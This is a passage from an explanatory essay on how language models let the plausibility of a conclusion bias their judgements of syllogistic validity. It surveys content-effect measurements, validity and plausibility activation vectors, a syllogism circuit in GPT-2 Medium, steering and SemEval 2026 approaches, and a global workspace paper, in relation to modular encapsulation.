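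The usual test is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid even though the conclusion is false. Psychologists have known at least since a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard that people often accept invalid syllogisms when they find the conclusion believable. Language models do something similar. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family reasoned more logically than the smaller ones and than people, but even the largest were sensitive to the order of the terms, which is irrelevant.

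Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, crossed validity with plausibility in 1,280 syllogisms. These covered all 64 possible pairs of premise types, with ten sets of terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Ten models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to classify each argument as valid or invalid. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias with a score called the content effect,

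$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{VP} - A_{VI}) + (A_{II} - A_{IP})\big].$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, the first subscript marks the argument as valid (V) or invalid (I), and the second marks the conclusion as plausible (P) or implausible (I). A score of 1 means plausibility alone determines the answer. They ran each model with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

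We can also calculate an outside share from their results if we treat a model's rate of "valid" answers as the output and assume the four groups are equally common.

| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100.0% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 0.348 | 24% |
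| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.7% | 93.1% | 86.6% | 100.0% | 0.096 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.3% | 60.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 0.213 | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.3% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.014 | 0.05% |

Both models clearly fail the test when they answer directly. They were right on only 61% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions. With chain of thought, the second model comes close to passing.

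A content effect of zero would not be enough to pass the test, because opposite effects can cancel here too. If a model were right about 90% of plausible arguments and 70% of implausible ones, whether or not they were valid, the difference would be 0.2 for valid arguments and −0.2 for invalid ones. This could easily happen if implausible sentences were harder for the model to process.

### Plausibility and validity inside the models

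Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined how the models represent validity and plausibility. They averaged the residual stream at the last token before the answer over the arguments that a model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. This gives a vector pointing from "invalid" towards "valid". They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from a task in which the model judged whether single statements were true.

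The two vectors point in similar directions. In late layers, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two comparison concepts. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector while the model judged validity reversed many of its answers. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the vectors were more similar.

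Some of the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors may come from how they were computed. Arguments were grouped by the model's answer, not by their actual validity, and a biased model calls more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible. If the four combinations of validity and plausibility were equally common, 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid when answering directly would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. The validity vector would then contain some plausibility even if the model represented the two properties separately. But this can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought nearly removed the bias but left the vectors about as similar.

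With chain of thought, some models almost stopped making biased judgements of validity, but adding the plausibility vector could still change their judgements. Either later parts of these models could use plausibility but seldom did, or the plausibility signal was weaker or more consistent with the right answer.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. If so, the bias fits Jarvis and colleagues' finding that networks give weight to outside information that helped them predict the answer. Bertolazzi and Gatt (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, found that further training on syllogisms reduced most reasoning biases, but examples in the prompt did not. The training used invented words, so believability could not help the models predict the answers.

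### A circuit for syllogisms

The vectors come from the end of the text, where a model may already have combined logic with everything else that affects its answer. A part that processes the logic earlier could still be encapsulated. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such a part in GPT-2 Medium. They gave the model prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured its logit difference, the score for "C" minus the score for "B". They replaced the second "B" with a new letter and used activation patching to find the components that connect the premises.

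The circuit corrects an error that the model introduces. Some early heads favour "B", because the first premise has already continued "All A are" with "B". Induction heads detect that "B" occurs twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this to write a signal against "B" at the position of "C". Later heads carry information from that position to the end of the prompt, and the model's preference changes from "B" to "C".

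When Kim and colleagues used letters as terms and set all the other heads to their average outputs, the circuit alone could restore the model's full performance. The circuit also worked when they used numbers instead of letters, or "Each A is B" instead of "All A are B". So for this narrow class of inputs, the mechanism does not depend on particular symbols.

They then used syllogisms written in words. Some had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit made the model worse at both. The circuit on its own restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that heads outside the circuit contribute beliefs about the world.

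If the outside heads pushed the model away from false conclusions, averaging them should have helped the circuit reach "blond". The circuit did worse without them, so the outside heads may help with these unusual sentences, or the circuit's own heads may respond differently when the premises are false. Only the second possibility would count against the circuit's encapsulation.

Another experiment changed only the subject, which is "men" in the first example. The subject shouldn't affect whether "mortal" or "humans" is the right completion. With letters, changing it made an average difference of 0.00 to the logit difference. With words, it lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66, about three times the original value, so the wrong answer then had the higher logit on average.

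The average change of zero for letters understates their effect. Kim and colleagues report it as 0.00 ± 0.64, and the result for words as 0.66 ± 1.27. If these ranges are standard deviations, replacing one letter with another often did change the logit difference, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. On that reading, the average squared change was about 0.4 for letters and 2.0 for words. The model therefore seems quite sensitive to the meaning of the words, and somewhat sensitive even to the choice of letter.

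GPT-2 Medium as a whole fails the test on these inputs. The experiment measured only the model's final scores, so it doesn't show whether the circuit itself fails. A simple follow-up would change "men" to another subject, keep the repeated term the same, and record the output of the attention head that suppresses that term. If the output stayed constant, the subject's meaning would have to affect the answer through other parts of the model.

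Even if the circuit passed the test, it would not be a general module for logic. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was right at least 60% of the time, but the model was almost always wrong on some of the others. Suppressing a repeated term gives the right answer in certain arguments without checking whether they are valid.

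Belief also has different effects in different models. Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 100% of the syllogisms with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Pythia-410M did better with false premises (51%) than with true ones (40%), the reverse of the usual bias. The choice of $O$ may matter here, because a component could be insensitive to one version of it and not to others. Kim and colleagues varied whether the premises were true, while Bertolazzi and colleagues varied whether the conclusion was. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024) counts an argument as conflicting with belief if any of its statements does.

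### Attempts to keep content out

Later studies have tried to make models ignore the content of arguments. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, added vectors to the activations while a model judged syllogisms, which reduced the content effect and improved accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues used the average difference between activations in the validity task and in the plausibility task. Adding this difference to the activations at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Since the weights did not change, the models must already have had much of what they needed to judge form, but nothing kept content from affecting that judgment.

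*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites the activations more thoroughly. It pairs each syllogism with an abstract version, such as "All A are B", and trains a small network at each layer to predict the abstract version's activations from the original's. If this worked perfectly, later layers would receive the same activations whatever the argument was about, and would be encapsulated from its content. But the added networks take the original activations as input, so a belief could still affect the activations they predict.

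The same division is easier to inspect in systems built for a 2026 competition at SemEval, a workshop where researchers compare programs on shared tasks. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the data as 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching and a language model to reduce each argument to its form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid forms. They report a perfect combined score for accuracy and freedom from the content effect.

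The table is encapsulated in the same way as memo's compiler, because it receives only the form. The step that extracts the form reads the whole argument, so a believable conclusion could still cause an error there. A perfect score means it caused none on these examples. Small nonzero scores are harder to interpret. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that the main ranking score is so sensitive, and the sample so small, that the data may not reliably separate a real content effect from noise.

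### The global workspace paper

The July 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) describes a different division inside language models. In one theory of consciousness, most of the brain's processing is automatic and hidden, but information in a *global workspace* is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses. The paper argues that language models have something that functions like this workspace. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of intermediate layers.

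The automatic processing outside the workspace may be hidden without being encapsulated like Fodor's modules. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the brain's control of posture and breathing, which we cannot observe in ourselves. Fodor calls this property limited central access. It concerns only the information flowing out of a process, so a hidden process may still have access to everything.

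The paper's main tool, the "Jacobian lens", also measures outward flow. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, it identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how each activation affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Like ablation, the lens shows what depends on an activation, but it does not show what information a component can use. A neuron could therefore contribute to the workspace whether or not it was encapsulated.

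The workspace could still be useful for testing encapsulation, because it may give much of the model, possibly including specialised components, access to outside information from many sources. An experimenter could take the workspace's signal for a concept unrelated to grammar, patch it into the input of a neuron for subject-verb agreement, and record whether the neuron's output changes. The neuron would have to be in or after the workspace's band of layers, because the workspace can't affect earlier layers during the same run. This probably rules out the early language neurons that Han and colleagues found.
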